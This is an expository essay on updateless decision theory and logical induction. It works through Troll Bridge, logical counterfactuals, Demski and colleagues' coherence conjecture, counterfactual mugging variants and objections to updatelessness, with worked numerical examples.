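Exploration causes a stranger problem when something in the environment punishes it. *Troll Bridge* presents an example that Sam Eisenstat analyzed. An agent can cross a bridge or take another route worth 0. Crossing safely is worth 10, but if the agent crosses for a bad reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.

In one version, the agent follows the chicken rule, under which it takes any action to which it assigns probability 0. The rule is meant to stop an agent from rejecting an action merely because it has proved that it won't take it. If neither crossing the bridge nor staying off it has probability 0, the agent takes the action with the higher conditional expectation, and it stays off if the two are equal. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because P(cross) is 0.

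It looks as though the agent should simply cross. Yet if it gives probability 1 to everything it can prove, it will refuse. Let X be the statement "if I cross, my utility is −10". The agent can reason as follows:

1. Suppose that X is provable, and that I cross.
2. Since X is provable, my expected utility for crossing is −10, which is less than 0.
3. I therefore did not cross because it looked better, so I must have crossed because P(cross) was 0.
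4. In that case the troll blows up the bridge, and my utility is −10.
5. So if X is provable, X is true.

Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, states that a system able to prove "if X is provable, then X is true" can also prove X. The agent therefore proves X and does not cross. Its decision does not depend on how likely it thinks an explosion is. Even if an explosion had a utility of -0.000001 and a safe crossing had a utility of 10, the agent would not cross.

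One reader thought it reasonable to refuse to cross in a similar version of the problem, where the bridge explodes if the agent's logic is inconsistent. If the agent could cross only by relying on a proof that its logic is sound, crossing would be a sign that the logic is unsound. Demski replied by comparing the agent to a chess player, who has to work out where a move leads without first assuming that only a mad player would make it. Otherwise the player might avoid a good move because it looks mad, even though it looks mad only because the player avoids it.

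Random exploration does not solve the problem, because the troll can treat exploration as a bad reason too. Demski claims that a LIEDT agent may cross successfully for a long time, earning 10 each time, until one day it finds the proof and stops. He leaves out the details. On any given day a bounded agent has found only finitely many proofs, and Löb's theorem does not apply directly to such a limited system. Demski maintains that the agent only needs to accept the proofs it finds and eventually find this one.

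Demski also thinks policy selection fails here. An early enough market would not have found the proof, but f(n) keeps growing, so a later one would. This conclusion is less secure because it rests on a proof sketch that he says he has not checked in detail.

### Conditional expectations and logical counterfactuals

Soares and Fallenstein conclude that an agent should not rely on conditional expectations. They want a theory of logical counterfactuals, which would describe how the world would differ if the agent's program had a different output. Supposing a different output is contradictory if the program provably has only one, so the theory would have to specify which laws of logic the supposition breaks and how it affects everything else. For example, if the program's output changes, the output of an exact copy should change too. An opponent that matches the agent 80 per cent of the time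 should be affected less, and there is no general method for working out such effects.

One method is to choose an action by looking for proofs of statements of the form "if the program outputs a, the outcome is o". Soares and Fallenstein show how this can fail for a program that always outputs Low. Suppose High, Med and Low lead to outcomes worth 3, 2 and 1. Since the program provably never outputs Med, every statement beginning "if the program outputs Med" is provable, including "if the program outputs Med, the outcome is worth 3". The method may therefore recommend Med over High. Soares and Fallenstein hoped that a better account of logical uncertainty would help, but they were unsure whether a satisfactory theory of logical counterfactuals exists.

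Demski argues that whatever theory an agent uses, its counterfactual expectations should equal its conditional ones, because otherwise a bookie can exploit the difference. Suppose that just before deciding, an agent gives probability 0.2 to doing a. Its conditional expectation of u given a is 10, but its counterfactual expectation, which it uses to choose, is only 4. The bookie offers a contract under which the agent pays 7 and receives u if it does a, and which lapses otherwise. In advance the contract is worth 0.2 × (10 − 7) = 0.6, so the agent is willing to pay 0.5 for it. But when the agent considers doing a, it expects to receive 4 and pay 7, so it will let the bookie cancel the contract for nothing. If it does something else, the contract lapses, so it loses 0.5 either way. The bookie can scale down the amounts so that the bets do not affect the decision.

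*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) presents a related argument against causal decision theory. The argument also uses bets at different times to guarantee a loss.

Demski's argument is weakest for improbable actions, where conditional expectations are least reliable. In *Dutch-Booking CDT*, he notes that the loss is proportional to the probability of the action. If the agent in the example gave action *a* a probability of 0.0002 instead of 0.2, the bookie could charge no more than 0.0006 for the contract. Demski was unsure how much weight such arguments deserve. The argument also assumes that the agent might deliberately choose *a*. If the agent takes *a* only when forced to explore or struck by a cosmic ray, it may never consider the action in the way that leads it to give up the contract.

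By 2021, Demski favoured a compromise in which an agent's counterfactual expectations would agree with its conditional expectations in practice, but the agent would not calculate them from the conditional ones. This would block the Troll Bridge proof at the second step. Even if the agent could prove that crossing led to −10, its counterfactual expectation for crossing might still be 10, so it might cross because crossing looked better. The troll would then have no reason to blow up the bridge. With the proof blocked, the conditional expectation could also be 10, so a bookie would have no difference between the two expectations to exploit.

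Demski had not worked out how to make counterfactual and conditional expectations agree. Suppose a perfect predictor puts $10 in a large box if it expects the agent to leave behind a small box containing $1. An agent that takes only the large box gets $10, but may believe that it would have got $11 by taking both. If its counterfactual beliefs are separate from its conditional ones, it may never see evidence against this belief. One alternative Demski considered was a new kind of conditional bet that still lapses when its condition is false, but whose price need not reflect every proof about what the condition implies. The agent would then have to give up the usual ratio for conditional expectations, a ratio that additive prices require.

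The 2025 conjecture relies on conditional expectations, but its conditions are harder to learn about than "I take $10". In Demski and colleagues' formulation, the agent must evaluate E(u | π∗(Q) = a), where Q is a complete list of its beliefs. That list keeps growing and never recurs, so the agent cannot learn about such a condition by trying it repeatedly. It has to extrapolate from its beliefs about what similar actions have led to before.

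## Whether additivity makes conditioning on a policy work

Demski and colleagues conjecture that two constraints, real-value coherence and universal instantiation, would help a bounded UDT 1.0 agent form sensible values for E(u | π∗(Q) = a). They define both constraints too vaguely for the conjecture to be proved or refuted. But simple calculations show that additivity can leave the value of an unlikely action almost unconstrained, and that adding universal instantiation constrains it little further.

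### What the conjecture claims

Demski and colleagues want the agent to "reason sanely" about conditions of the form π∗(Q) = a, and they conjecture that "some form of real-value coherence", such as additivity, helps with this. They also add universal instantiation, a condition Martín Soto proposed. Under it, to the extent that an agent believes a general statement, it should also believe each instance, even when the instance is a large sentence that the market does not yet price.

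Their final, stronger claim is a conjecture that "some version of these assumptions" allows UDT 1.0 to be adapted to computational uncertainty. They hope this would lead to more realistic theorems about tiling, the property that an agent does not want to change how it will make later choices. The conjecture presumably also assumes the four constraints of Bayesian Logical Induction, which give the agent beliefs about its own future price lists.

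Several things remain open:

- Real-value coherence might cover only sums written as sums, or also some equalities that the agent has to work out.
- The agent might have to satisfy it exactly, within some margin, or only in the long run.
- It might apply to the agent's expectations given each policy-point, or only to its overall expectations. As the example of cancelling errors showed, overall expectations can be additive when the conditional ones are not.
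- Demski and colleagues do not define a sane value for E(u | π∗(Q) = a) when the agent will not in fact do a.

### How universal instantiation works

The sentence "whatever my beliefs are, if I press green then u is at least 7" is short, so a logical inductor can price it early and adjust the price as traders learn more. An instance is long because it replaces "whatever my beliefs are" with a complete price list Q. If the general sentence has a price of 0.8, universal instantiation requires the instance to have a price of at least 0.8, which propositional coherence alone would not require.

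The simplest reading is an inequality, for any object c that the language can name:

P(φ(c)) ≥ P(for every x, φ(x))

A stricter reading would make the agent certain of the sentence "if φ is true of everything, then φ is true of c". The inequality does not guarantee this. Suppose the general statement and the instance each have probability 0.8, and the probability that both are true is 0.6. The inequality holds, but the agent gives probability 0.2 to the general statement being true and the instance false.

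On either reading, the constraint is too strong if it applies exactly to every sentence. Suppose an agent is certain of the general rules that define addition and multiplication, and of the rules of equality, such as "if x = y and y = z, then x = z". Universal instantiation makes it certain of every instance of these rules. A calculation of the millionth digit of pi is a finite chain of such instances. Since the agent is also propositionally coherent, it must be certain of whatever follows from them by "and", "or" and "not", including the value of the digit. It must also be certain of the output of any program that halts, so it lacks the uncertainty that the theory is supposed to describe.

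The two readings differ for an agent that is only nearly certain of the rules. If the inequality gives each instance a price of at least 0.999, the result of a calculation that uses 100 instances must have a price of at least 0.9, but the result of one that uses 1,000 or more is unconstrained. On the stricter reading, the result must be at least as probable as all the rules together, however long the calculation is. Demski and colleagues do not discuss this problem, although their phrase "some version" leaves room for a weaker constraint, such as applying universal instantiation only to general statements about what the agent's actions lead to.

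### An earlier attempt

Soto and Demski had already tried to give a logical inductor the extra conditions that UDT needs in a 2023 technical report, *Logically Updateless Decision-Making*. *Martín Soto CV* also lists Alex Appel as an author of the report. The work came out of a summer fellowship at PIBBSS that year.

According to Demski and colleagues, the 2023 conditions were enough to specify a version of UDT, but "not a very good one", and no tiling theorem followed. They say the newer constraints are related to that work and include more recent ideas, but they do not list the 2023 conditions or explain what was wrong with that version.

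The report's second desideratum was a tiling result, which Soto cites in a comment under *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* as one way to make precise the idea that an agent doesn't need commitments. The earlier attempt is not much evidence against the conjecture, because the conjecture has different conditions. But it is a warning that adding enough conditions to define an updateless agent can still produce a poor one.

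### Expected utilities that must add up

Demski and colleagues do not test their constraints on an example, and none of the calculations that follow comes from their paper. Suppose u is between 0 and 10 and the agent has two actions at Q, a and b. Let 1_a and 1_b be the 0/1 variables for π∗(Q) = a and π∗(Q) = b. Since the agent's policy assigns exactly one action to Q, u equals u × 1_a + u × 1_b, and additivity gives

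E(u) = E(u × 1_a) + E(u × 1_b)

The agent therefore can't revise its estimate for one action in isolation. If it raises E(u × 1_a), it must lower E(u × 1_b) or raise E(u). Additivity for written sums isn't enough to guarantee this, because u is a single name and the agent must also recognise that the two products add up to it.

When the agent knows how its utility depends on its action, these constraints can be enough. In the five-and-ten problem, let a be taking $5 and b taking $10, so that

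u = 5 × 1_a + 10 × 1_b

Multiplying both sides by 1_b gives u × 1_b = 10 × 1_b, because 1_a and 1_b are never both 1. An agent whose expectations respect these equalities must have E(u | b) = 10 for any nonzero P(b), however small. Garrabrant's rich trader could therefore no longer hold this expectation at 0. For example, if P(b) were 0.01, the trader would need E(u × 1_b) = 0, but additivity and scaling would make E(u × 1_b) = 0.1.

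Usually the agent does not know the formula and has to estimate what each action leads to. Suppose that E(u) = 5 and P(a) = 0.9. The following table gives two sets of expectations that satisfy additivity:

| Expected utility given a | Expected utility given b | Sum of contributions | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 0.5 | 4.95 + 0.05 = 5 | a |
| 4.5 | 9.5 | 4.05 + 0.95 = 5 | b |

The estimates for a differ by only 1, but those for b differ by 9, and the agent's choice reverses. An ordinary probability distribution can produce either row, so an agent that obeyed every law of probability could still have either set of beliefs. The problem is therefore not that additivity is a weak form of coherence. To choose between the two sets of beliefs, the agent would need to know more about what b leads to.

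The less likely b is, the less the total constrains E(u | b). With P(a) at 0.999, E(u | a) must lie between about 4.995 and 5.005, while E(u | b) can be anything from 0 to 10. The agent might learn the value of a to within 0.01 from experience and still learn nothing about b. Forced exploration does not help either, because the beliefs Q never recur.

### General statements about unlikely actions

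Universal instantiation is supposed to provide the missing knowledge. Suppose the agent gives a price of 0.8 to the general statement "whatever my beliefs are, if I do a then u is at least 7". The instance for Q then also has a price of at least 0.8. In logic, however, an "if … then" sentence of this kind is false only when the first part is true and the second part is false. The constraint therefore says only that the combination "I do a at Q and u is below 7" has probability at most 0.2. Dividing by the probability of a gives

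P(u ≥ 7 | a) ≥ 1 − 0.2 / P(a)

| Probability of a | Minimum probability that u is at least 7, given a |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 or less | 0 |

So the general statement is informative about actions the agent will probably take, but not about actions with a probability of 0.2 or less.

An agent may give a high probability to "if I do a, then u is at least 7" only because it is confident that it will not do a. If P(a) is 0.1, the agent can coherently give probability 0.95 both to that sentence and to "if I do a, then u is below 7". Conditional on a, u is then equally likely to be above or below 7.

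Conflicting generalisations cause a further problem. Suppose the agent learned the rule "pressing green earns $10" from days when the price of S was high, and the rule "pressing green earns nothing" from days when the price of T was low. It gives each rule a price of 0.9. In belief state Q, the price of S is high and the price of T is low, so both rules apply. Their instances at Q can both be true only if the agent doesn't press green there, so they can each have a probability of 0.9 only if P(green) is at most 0.2. The agent therefore concludes that it probably won't press green, when it should conclude that one of its rules has an exception.

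The general statements an agent could learn from experience would more often be about what happens when it actually has certain beliefs and acts on them, and these have an even weaker effect. If Q has a one in a million chance of arising, "my beliefs are Q and I do a" has a probability of at most one in a million. The agent would then need to give the general statement a probability of at least 0.9999999 to guarantee that a good outcome has a probability of at least 0.9 given that condition.

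Thinking longer does not necessarily help. If the axioms do not prove a general statement, the probability a logical inductor assigns to it stays below 1 even in the limit. If that limit is 0.999, the statement no longer constrains the agent's beliefs about an action at all once the action's probability falls below 0.001. As the agent learns which actions it tends to take, the others may well become this improbable.

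A stronger axiom would avoid this problem if it required the agent to keep the same confidence in the general statement when it supposes "I do a". On the stricter reading of universal instantiation, P(u ≥ 7 | a) would then be at least 0.8, however unlikely a was. But no agent could follow such a rule for every general statement. For instance, the probability of "I never do a" has to be 0 given that the agent does a. In other cases the action is evidence that should change the agent's beliefs. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that takes its best action only when cosmic rays have struck its hardware, and this agent is right to infer from the action that something is broken. The axiom would therefore have to specify which beliefs the agent should hold fixed when it imagines doing something else, which is the question a theory of logical counterfactuals was meant to answer.

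### Errors larger than the stakes

Suppose next that the agent might end up in any of a million belief states, all equally likely, and that what it would do in Q affects its utility only if it gets there. Since u is between 0 and 10, the choice between a and b at Q can change the agent's prior expected utility by at most

10 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.00001

An error of 0.001 in the price of one option is a hundred times as large, so it would decide the comparison regardless of which action is better. Equal errors in both prices do no harm, but additivity in the long run does not make the errors equal.

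Garrabrant and colleagues prove additivity only in the limit, with no computable rate of convergence, while the number of possible belief states grows very quickly. Assigning each of a hundred unrelated sentences a probability to one decimal place allows 11¹⁰⁰ belief states, or about 10¹⁰⁴. For an updateless agent's choices to improve with time, its errors would have to shrink faster than the probabilities of its individual belief states.

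The two difficulties also compound, because dividing by a small P(b) magnifies any error in E(u × 1_b). If P(b) is 0.001, an agent comparing actions whose expected utilities differ by 0.00001 would need the original price to be accurate to within 0.00000001.

Exact additivity would help here because the agent could write each expected utility as a sum over all the belief states it might reach, and the terms that do not depend on its action at Q would cancel. With approximate additivity, those terms may not cancel exactly. If each of a million terms is wrong by 0.000000001, the errors can add up to 0.001.

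The choice at Q also matters more if the agent thinks it is linked to its choices elsewhere. Suppose the agent would act the same way in 10,000 similar belief states. The choice can then change its expected utility by up to 0.1, well above the error. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* gets the same advantage by comparing short programs, each of which determines the agent's action in many belief states. But a UDT 1.0 agent has to get it from its beliefs about how its choices are linked, and additivity doesn't guarantee that those beliefs are right. They may even be the kind that lead the agent to press the red button twice.

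### What a proof would have to supply

A proof of the conjecture would first need a precise axiom. Additivity for written sums alone is too weak to be useful, and universal instantiation for every sentence eliminates too much uncertainty. One candidate in between is a finite list of relations that grows every day. The list might contain the fact that u equals u × 1_a + u × 1_b, along with instances of some general rules. The agent would have to respect every relation on the day's list exactly, but could remain uncertain about their more distant consequences if the list omits the steps that lead to them.

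The paper would then need an inductor that satisfies the axiom. For the sentences the market already prices, the argument behind the original algorithm seems to carry over. Each day the deductive process could add the listed relations to its proven facts. The algorithm would then choose prices only from weighted averages of the worlds in which those facts are true. These averages form a convex set, meaning that it contains every mixture of any two of them, and fixed-point theorems apply to such sets. At the fixed point, the combined trader gains nothing in any permitted world. The resulting expectations are additive for the listed relations, except for rounding from using finitely many thresholds.

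This sketch leaves out the hardest part. Sentences about π∗(Q) are large, so no trader corrects their prices. The proof would have to show that one can extend the small prices to the large sentences while satisfying Eisenstat's four constraints, additivity and universal instantiation together. Some combinations of requirements are impossible to satisfy. For example, if the market prices "the millionth digit of pi is even" at 0.5, no extension can be consistent with both that price and every step of a calculation of the digit. Even where extensions exist, there may be many, and they can differ on the expectations that UDT needs. One might give the first row of the table above and another the second.

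So the proof would also have to control expectations conditional on unlikely policy-points. This requires an account of the right value for an action that the agent passes over and so can never check. *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* avoids the difficulty by assuming that the agent has a trusted set of axioms about logical counterfactuals, which can prove what the agent would have earned under another strategy. It then asks whether a substitute for updatelessness would follow. Demski and colleagues do not assume any such axioms, so their coherence constraints would have to determine what the agent would have earned.

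The guarantee would not have to cover every estimate. An agent chooses well if it does not underestimate the best action and does not overestimate the others by enough to change the ranking. In a repeated decision, the agent tends to correct overestimates because it takes the overrated action and gets less than it expected, but underestimates can last forever because it may never try the underrated action. A useful theorem might therefore show only that the agent never greatly underestimates good actions, which is weaker than accuracy but still stronger than anything that follows from additivity.

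### Work since the conjecture

No proof or refutation seems to have appeared by October 2026. The closest follow-up is *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an undated, unreviewed draft on the website of a mathematics doctoral student who gives only the name Ed. It cites work from September 2025. The draft considers an agent that acts on two observations in each of many rounds, where a fixed table gives the average utility of each pair of actions. It combines a Bayesian logical inductor with the learning agent of Oesterheld and colleagues, and argues that the agent's preference for modifying itself shrinks to zero on average.

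The draft assumes real-value coherence and universal instantiation, and uses them for more than Demski and colleagues' examples support. In one step, it relies on real-value coherence to ensure that an agent with accurate estimates of two values also becomes confident about which is larger. Additivity does not imply this. Suppose the agent knows that one value is 0.5, and thinks the other is 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4. Its estimate of the second value is 0.6. If the second value is actually 0.6, the estimate is exactly right, but the agent gives a probability of only 0.6 to the true statement that the second value is larger. The draft's separate condition on the accuracy of the agent's probabilities might ensure the needed confidence, but that confidence would then come from the separate condition rather than from additivity.

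Another step relies on universal instantiation to apply a learned estimate to a particular action, even when the agent conditions on taking that action. This step fails for unlikely actions if the constraint is only a minimum price for each instance. The draft partly avoids this problem by requiring the events it conditions on to have a probability above zero in the limit. It also uses a finite set of observations, so it does not cover conditions that contain a whole belief state.

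One example in *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* shows that conditional expectations can mislead an agent even when it knows the whole table. The agent chooses c or d at one observation and x or y at the other:

| | With x | With y |
|---|---|---|
| c | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| d | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Choosing c is better than choosing d, whatever the agent does at the other observation. But suppose the agent is certain that it will choose y if it chooses c, and x if it chooses d. Its conditional expectations are then 0.2 for c and 0.8 for d, so it chooses d. These expectations are coherent, but they lead the agent to miss the best pair, c and x, which is worth 0.9.

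The draft offers two ways to rule out such cases. The first assumes that the action the agent takes at one observation is best whatever it does at the other. The proof then needs no expectations conditional on actions the agent does not take. This assumption is demanding, since it fails for the red and green buttons even if the agent presses green both times, because red would have been better if the other press had been red.

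The second way is for the agent to commit to trying every pair of actions infinitely often, on a shrinking fraction of rounds. It can then learn the table directly, without assuming anything about how its choices are linked. As the draft acknowledges, an agent that acts only once cannot do this. Neither can an agent whose policy-points are complete belief states.

Demski has "de-prioritized" perfecting decision theory, including the attempt to combine UDT with learning, according to MATS's *Abram Demski*, a page for applicants to a research mentoring programme. He now uses logical inductors to study when one learning process should trust another if both update on what they learn. *What comes with cheap math*, a 2026 post about a project on trust between logical inductors, reports a number of possible results, many of them produced with AI systems and not yet checked by a person. It also lists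 the project's gaps, including that its set-up "ignores updatelessness".

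## When an updateless agent should act as if it had updated

An agent with additive expectations and a price for every policy-point would still need a prior worth following. Demski and colleagues call a bounded agent's prior "terrible", because a logical inductor's early prices can be almost anything. An agent that followed those prices forever would base every decision on the beliefs it held when it knew least.

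An agent that updates would refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging and lose the other advantages of UDT. Demski and colleagues want a prior under which an updateless agent acts as if it had updated whenever that is to its advantage. With ordinary observations, UDT often does this already.

### Splitting expected utility into branches

Take a list of possible observations, exactly one of which the agent will make. Let φ be a statement about its policy, such as "on seeing o₁, I do a". By the law of total expectation,

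E(u | φ) = P(o₁ | φ) × E(u | φ, o₁) + … + P(oₙ | φ) × E(u | φ, oₙ)

Each term is one branch. Suppose the agent's choice at o₁ affects neither the probability of any observation nor the expected utility in any other branch. When the agent compares doing a at o₁ with doing b there, all the other terms cancel, and the difference is

P(o₁) × [E(u | a, o₁) − E(u | b, o₁)]

Since P(o₁) is positive and the same for both actions, the updateless agent prefers the action that would look better after updating on o₁. This is why it states the usual probabilities in Dai's example of drawing balls from an urn. But in counterfactual mugging, a policy of paying on heads adds $100 to the tails branch, so the terms do not cancel. In Demski and colleagues' summary, UDT behaves updatefully "unless it thinks it has a good reason not to". They note that Dai described similar conditions in 2009.

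An updateless agent will act as if it had updated only if its choice has a negligible effect on other branches. If observation o₁ is improbable, the agent's choice after seeing it barely changes prior expected utility within that branch, so even a slight effect on other branches can outweigh it. An agent that distinguishes many possible observations must therefore be very confident that its choices don't affect other branches, or it will not behave as if it had updated.

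### Counterfactual mugging with evidence

Demski and colleagues illustrate the idea with a biased coin. Omega picks the coin's chance of heads uniformly between 0 and 1, then tosses the coin several times in front of the agent before the toss that counts. If that toss lands heads, Omega asks for $10, and if it lands tails, Omega may pay $100, as before.

If k of the n demonstration tosses land heads, the probability of heads on the next toss is

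h = (k + 1)/(n + 2)

This formula is Laplace's rule of succession. After ten tosses, for example, h is 1/2 if five were heads and 11/12 if all ten were.

When the final toss lands tails, Omega has to predict whether the agent would have paid on heads. In Version A, it considers only what the agent would have done after seeing the same demonstration tosses. A policy of paying on that evidence then affects no other evidence branch, and its expected value given the evidence is

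100 × (1 − h) − 10 × h = 100 − 110h

This is positive if h is below 10/11, so the agent should pay below that threshold and refuse above it. Nine heads out of nine give exactly 10/11, which leaves the agent indifferent. Ten out of ten give 11/12, so the agent should refuse.

In Version B, Omega pays the $100 with a probability equal to the total probability that the agent would pay, taken over all the evidence it might have seen. Let P(e) be the prior probability of evidence e. A policy of paying on e raises the chance of the prize by P(e) in every tails branch, including those where the agent saw something else. Tails has a prior probability of ½, so the policy gains P(e) × ½ × $100. It costs P(e) × h × $10. Dividing by P(e) leaves

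50 − 10h

which is never below 40. The agent should therefore pay whatever it has seen. The table gives both values for ten demonstration tosses:

| Heads out of ten | h | Value of paying, Version A | Value of paying, Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/12 | $90.83 | $49.17 |
| 5 | 1/2 | $45.00 | $45.00 |
| 9 | 5/6 | $8.33 | $41.67 |
| 10 | 11/12 | −$0.83 | $40.83 |

Each number of heads from 0 to 10 has a prior probability of 1/11. Always paying is worth $45 on average in both versions. Refusing after ten heads raises the average in Version A by only about 8 cents.

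Demski and colleagues conclude that UDT 1.1 updates on information exactly when Omega's reasoning does. They describe the evidence in Version B as irrelevant and say that the agent treats the coin as fair. Treating the coin as fair gives the right decision at these stakes, but not in general. The evidence still affects the cost term, though not the prize term, because the agent pays only if the coin actually lands heads. If Omega asked for $60, an agent that treated the coin as fair would value paying at 50 − 30 = $20 and always pay. The correct value is 50 − 60h, which is negative when h is above 5/6, so the agent should refuse after ten heads out of ten.

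Version B also depends on how Omega takes the average. Suppose Omega used the coin's true bias, instead of the uniform prior, to calculate how likely the agent was to see each piece of evidence. A run of ten heads is common only with coins that rarely land tails, so a policy of paying after such a run would seldom earn the prize. Averaging over the possible biases gives 100 − 110h, as in Version A. Version B therefore requires Omega to ignore both the coin's true bias and the tosses the agent saw.

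### Why the argument does not yet cover logical uncertainty

Like the demonstration tosses, further thinking improves a bounded agent's poor starting estimate. If nothing elsewhere depends on how the agent would have reacted to a different result, it should act on the result it gets. Its arbitrary early prices would then do little harm. Demski and colleagues hope for a theory of this kind but do not have one.

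The other branches cancel only if the agent's expectations are additive over branches, and a logical inductor's expectations are guaranteed to be additive only in the limit.

The formula also needs a list of possible observations, exactly one of which the agent will make. The outcomes of ten coin tosses are easy to list, but there is no obvious list of the ways an agent's beliefs might change as it thinks. If Eisenstat's construction works, the list could consist of complete belief states, but the agent would then need sensible expectations given each of them.

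Even with both of these, the agent would rely on its prior to judge whether its choices affect other branches. Demski gives the example of Lizard World. An agent on Earth gives some prior probability to a world ruled by lizards, who reward anyone whose policy is to update. Suppose the reward is worth $1 million and paying a counterfactual mugger on Earth is worth $45. An updateless agent will refuse the mugger if its prior probability for Lizard World is above about one in 22,000. This is the earlier Nomega problem with a much larger reward. A broad prior may contain many such worlds.

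One reader objected that ordinary Bayesians have the same difficulty, since they might avoid apples all their lives in the hope of a reward after death. Demski thinks the problem is worse for UDT, because an agent that updates can ignore the lizards once it knows it is on Earth, but an updateless agent never can. Another reader suggested that worlds which reward a behaviour might cancel out worlds which punish it. Demski accepted that he had overstated the problem, but he doubted that everything would cancel. An arbitrary prior can easily contain bad reasons not to update, and additivity does not remove them.

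### Plannable and unplanned observations

Diffractor's *UDT1.01* distinguishes two kinds of information that affect what an agent does. A plannable observation is one the agent could prepare for by writing a response in a table. An unplanned observation is one for which it could not, or did not, write a response. In the biased-coin game, the sequence of tosses is plannable. The expected values the agent calculates while filling in its table are unplanned, because it reacts to them without a planned response.

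An agent could try to plan for the results of its calculations as well, but the table would grow quickly. Ten yes-or-no signals can form 1,024 sequences. If each signal comes with one calculated estimate between 0 and 1, rounded to one decimal place, each step has 22 possibilities and there are about 27 trillion sequences. To choose good responses to them all, the agent would have to do further calculations, and again it would not have planned for their results. Diffractor regards this regress as the basic obstacle to combining updatelessness with logical uncertainty.

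Diffractor therefore proposes a more modest standard. An agent may react to unplanned information as it arrives, but it should never do worse than it would have with a fixed plan that used only plannable information. The UDT1.01 algorithm is meant to meet this standard. Suppose an agent has some rule for choosing which algorithm to run after each plannable observation. Under Diffractor's assumptions, the agent will estimate that running UDT1.01 slightly more often at any point is at least as good as running any other algorithm slightly more often. Diffractor calls the assumptions "concerningly strong" and found that a logical inductor could not simply be plugged into the algorithm.

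The distinction helps least when Omega uses a digit of pi as its coin. The agent learns the digit by calculating it, so it often won't have planned for it, and an agent that reacts to the digit without a plan will refuse to pay. The agent can pay only if it planned for both outcomes before it knew the digit.

### Doubts from universal inductors

Universal inductors seemed to offer a way to plan for both. Because they learn arithmetic by conditioning, an agent might treat theorems as observations. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* describes such a procedure. The agent groups possible worlds by which policy its decision process outputs in them and picks the policy with the highest expected utility. It then applies that policy to the theorems proved so far.

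According to the post, this fails because universal inductors model uncertainty about which theory is true, but the agent needs to be uncertain about the outputs of computations. If the axioms leave a sentence open, some consistent theories make it true and others make it false, so a universal inductor can spread its probability over both. But a digit of pi is the same in every consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic.

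Suppose Omega asks an agent for $1 if a distant binary digit of pi is 0. If the digit is 1, Omega pays the agent $2, provided the agent would have paid when asked. Suppose also that the agent uses a universal inductor that has run long enough to predict the digit. If the inductor predicts 1, a policy of paying is worth about $2, and Omega will almost certainly never ask for the money. If it predicts 0, the agent refuses to pay. The agent therefore pays only in a case it considers practically impossible, so it acts as if it had updated on the digit.

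It is also unclear what Omega would be predicting. To predict what the agent would do if the digit were different, Omega has to imagine the agent's calculations giving a different answer. But an inductor's traders may calculate the digit in many ways, some of them hard to recognise. If Omega alters only the calculations it recognises, it may make different predictions about two inductors with identical prices. The game would then reward agents for how they calculate rather than what they do, which is usually considered unfair in this literature.

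One reply describes a version in which nobody has to imagine false arithmetic. At an early time, no one can learn anything about whether a certain digit is odd or even. Omega sets a number p equal to its own probability that the agent will later pay, given that the digit is odd. Later, everyone can calculate the digit. If it is even, the agent receives $10 with probability p. If it is odd, the agent may pay $1. At even odds, a policy of paying that Omega foresees with certainty is worth

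½ × $10 − ½ × $1 = $4.50

This game is well defined, and an agent that updates on the digit will do badly at it. The problem with altered calculations therefore affects some versions of logical counterfactual mugging, but it does not show that an agent can always ignore the other possible answer.

### How much mathematics the prior should include

Demski separates easier cases from harder ones in *Two Types of Updatelessness*. In the easier, "all-upside" cases, deciding from an earlier point of view benefits the agent in its actual situation. For example, a predictor may reward the agent for reliably taking the smaller sum. The harder, "mixed-upside" cases include counterfactual mugging, where the benefit goes to a possible self that the agent no longer believes in, so whether paying is worthwhile depends entirely on the prior. Demski suspects that agents could handle the easier cases with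 firm guarantees, but that the harder ones require compromise.

He asks what should happen if Omega bases its game on whether a large number is prime, since an agent can run any number of simple tests before deciding. Suppose the number has about 100 digits, and Omega asks for $10 if it is not prime and pays $1,000 if it is. Paying is worthwhile if the probability that the number is prime exceeds 1/101. About one in 230 numbers of this size is prime, so an agent that has done no tests should refuse. If the agent has noticed that the number is odd, the probability rises to about 1/115, and the agent should still refuse. If it has also checked that 3 does not divide the number, the probability is about 1/77, and it should pay. A complete test would show whether the number is prime, and an agent that used the result would refuse whenever Omega asked.

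Demski sees no clear line between knowing too little mathematics and knowing too much. Policy selection has the same difficulty, since it requires choosing how early a market to consult.

The decision also depends on how Omega chose its question. In the discussion under Demski's post, one reader imagined Omega asking for payment because it would have rewarded the agent if the second prime number were 4. Paying would be foolish if Omega searched only for complicated falsehoods. But Demski thinks that if Omega is equally likely to pick true and false statements, paying even in an absurd case might be part of a policy that does well on average.

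### Objections to updatelessness about mathematics

Cole Wyeth objects to updatelessness in general in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*. He argues that an updateless agent might follow a stupid strategy forever because it was once wrong about mathematics. He also says it is unclear how far back the agent should go to find its prior. Some supporters of UDT would go back to before the agent existed, when it knew nothing about the universe.

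The branch calculation answers part of this objection. Suppose an agent's prior gives "the digit is even" a probability of 0.99, but the digit is odd. The agent can calculate the digit before saying whether it is even or odd, and wins $1 if it is right. On its prior, always saying "even" is worth 99 cents, while stating whatever the calculation shows is worth $1 if it fully trusts the calculation. The agent will give the right answer despite its early mistake.

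The mistake matters when the payoff in one branch depends on what the agent would do in another. Suppose Omega asks for $10 if the digit is odd, and pays $1 if it is even and the agent would have paid had it been odd. On the same prior, paying is worth 0.99 × $1 − 0.01 × $10 = $0.89, so the agent hands over $10 after proving that the digit is odd. If it made the same mistake about a new digit every day, and half the digits were odd, it would lose an average of $4.50 a day indefinitely. Wyeth's objection is sound for cases like this.

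Wyeth suggests that a suitable prior might make nearly all commitments look bad until the agent is clever enough to judge them, but he does not know how to construct one. His alternative is an agent that uses evidential decision theory to choose its future policy, based on everything it currently knows. The result is called "Son of EDT". It would pay Omega if it had foreseen the game and committed to paying beforehand. Wyeth admits that such an agent might start modifying itself as soon as it was switched on, when it knew almost nothing. But it could at least use whatever mathematics it had learned by the time of each change.

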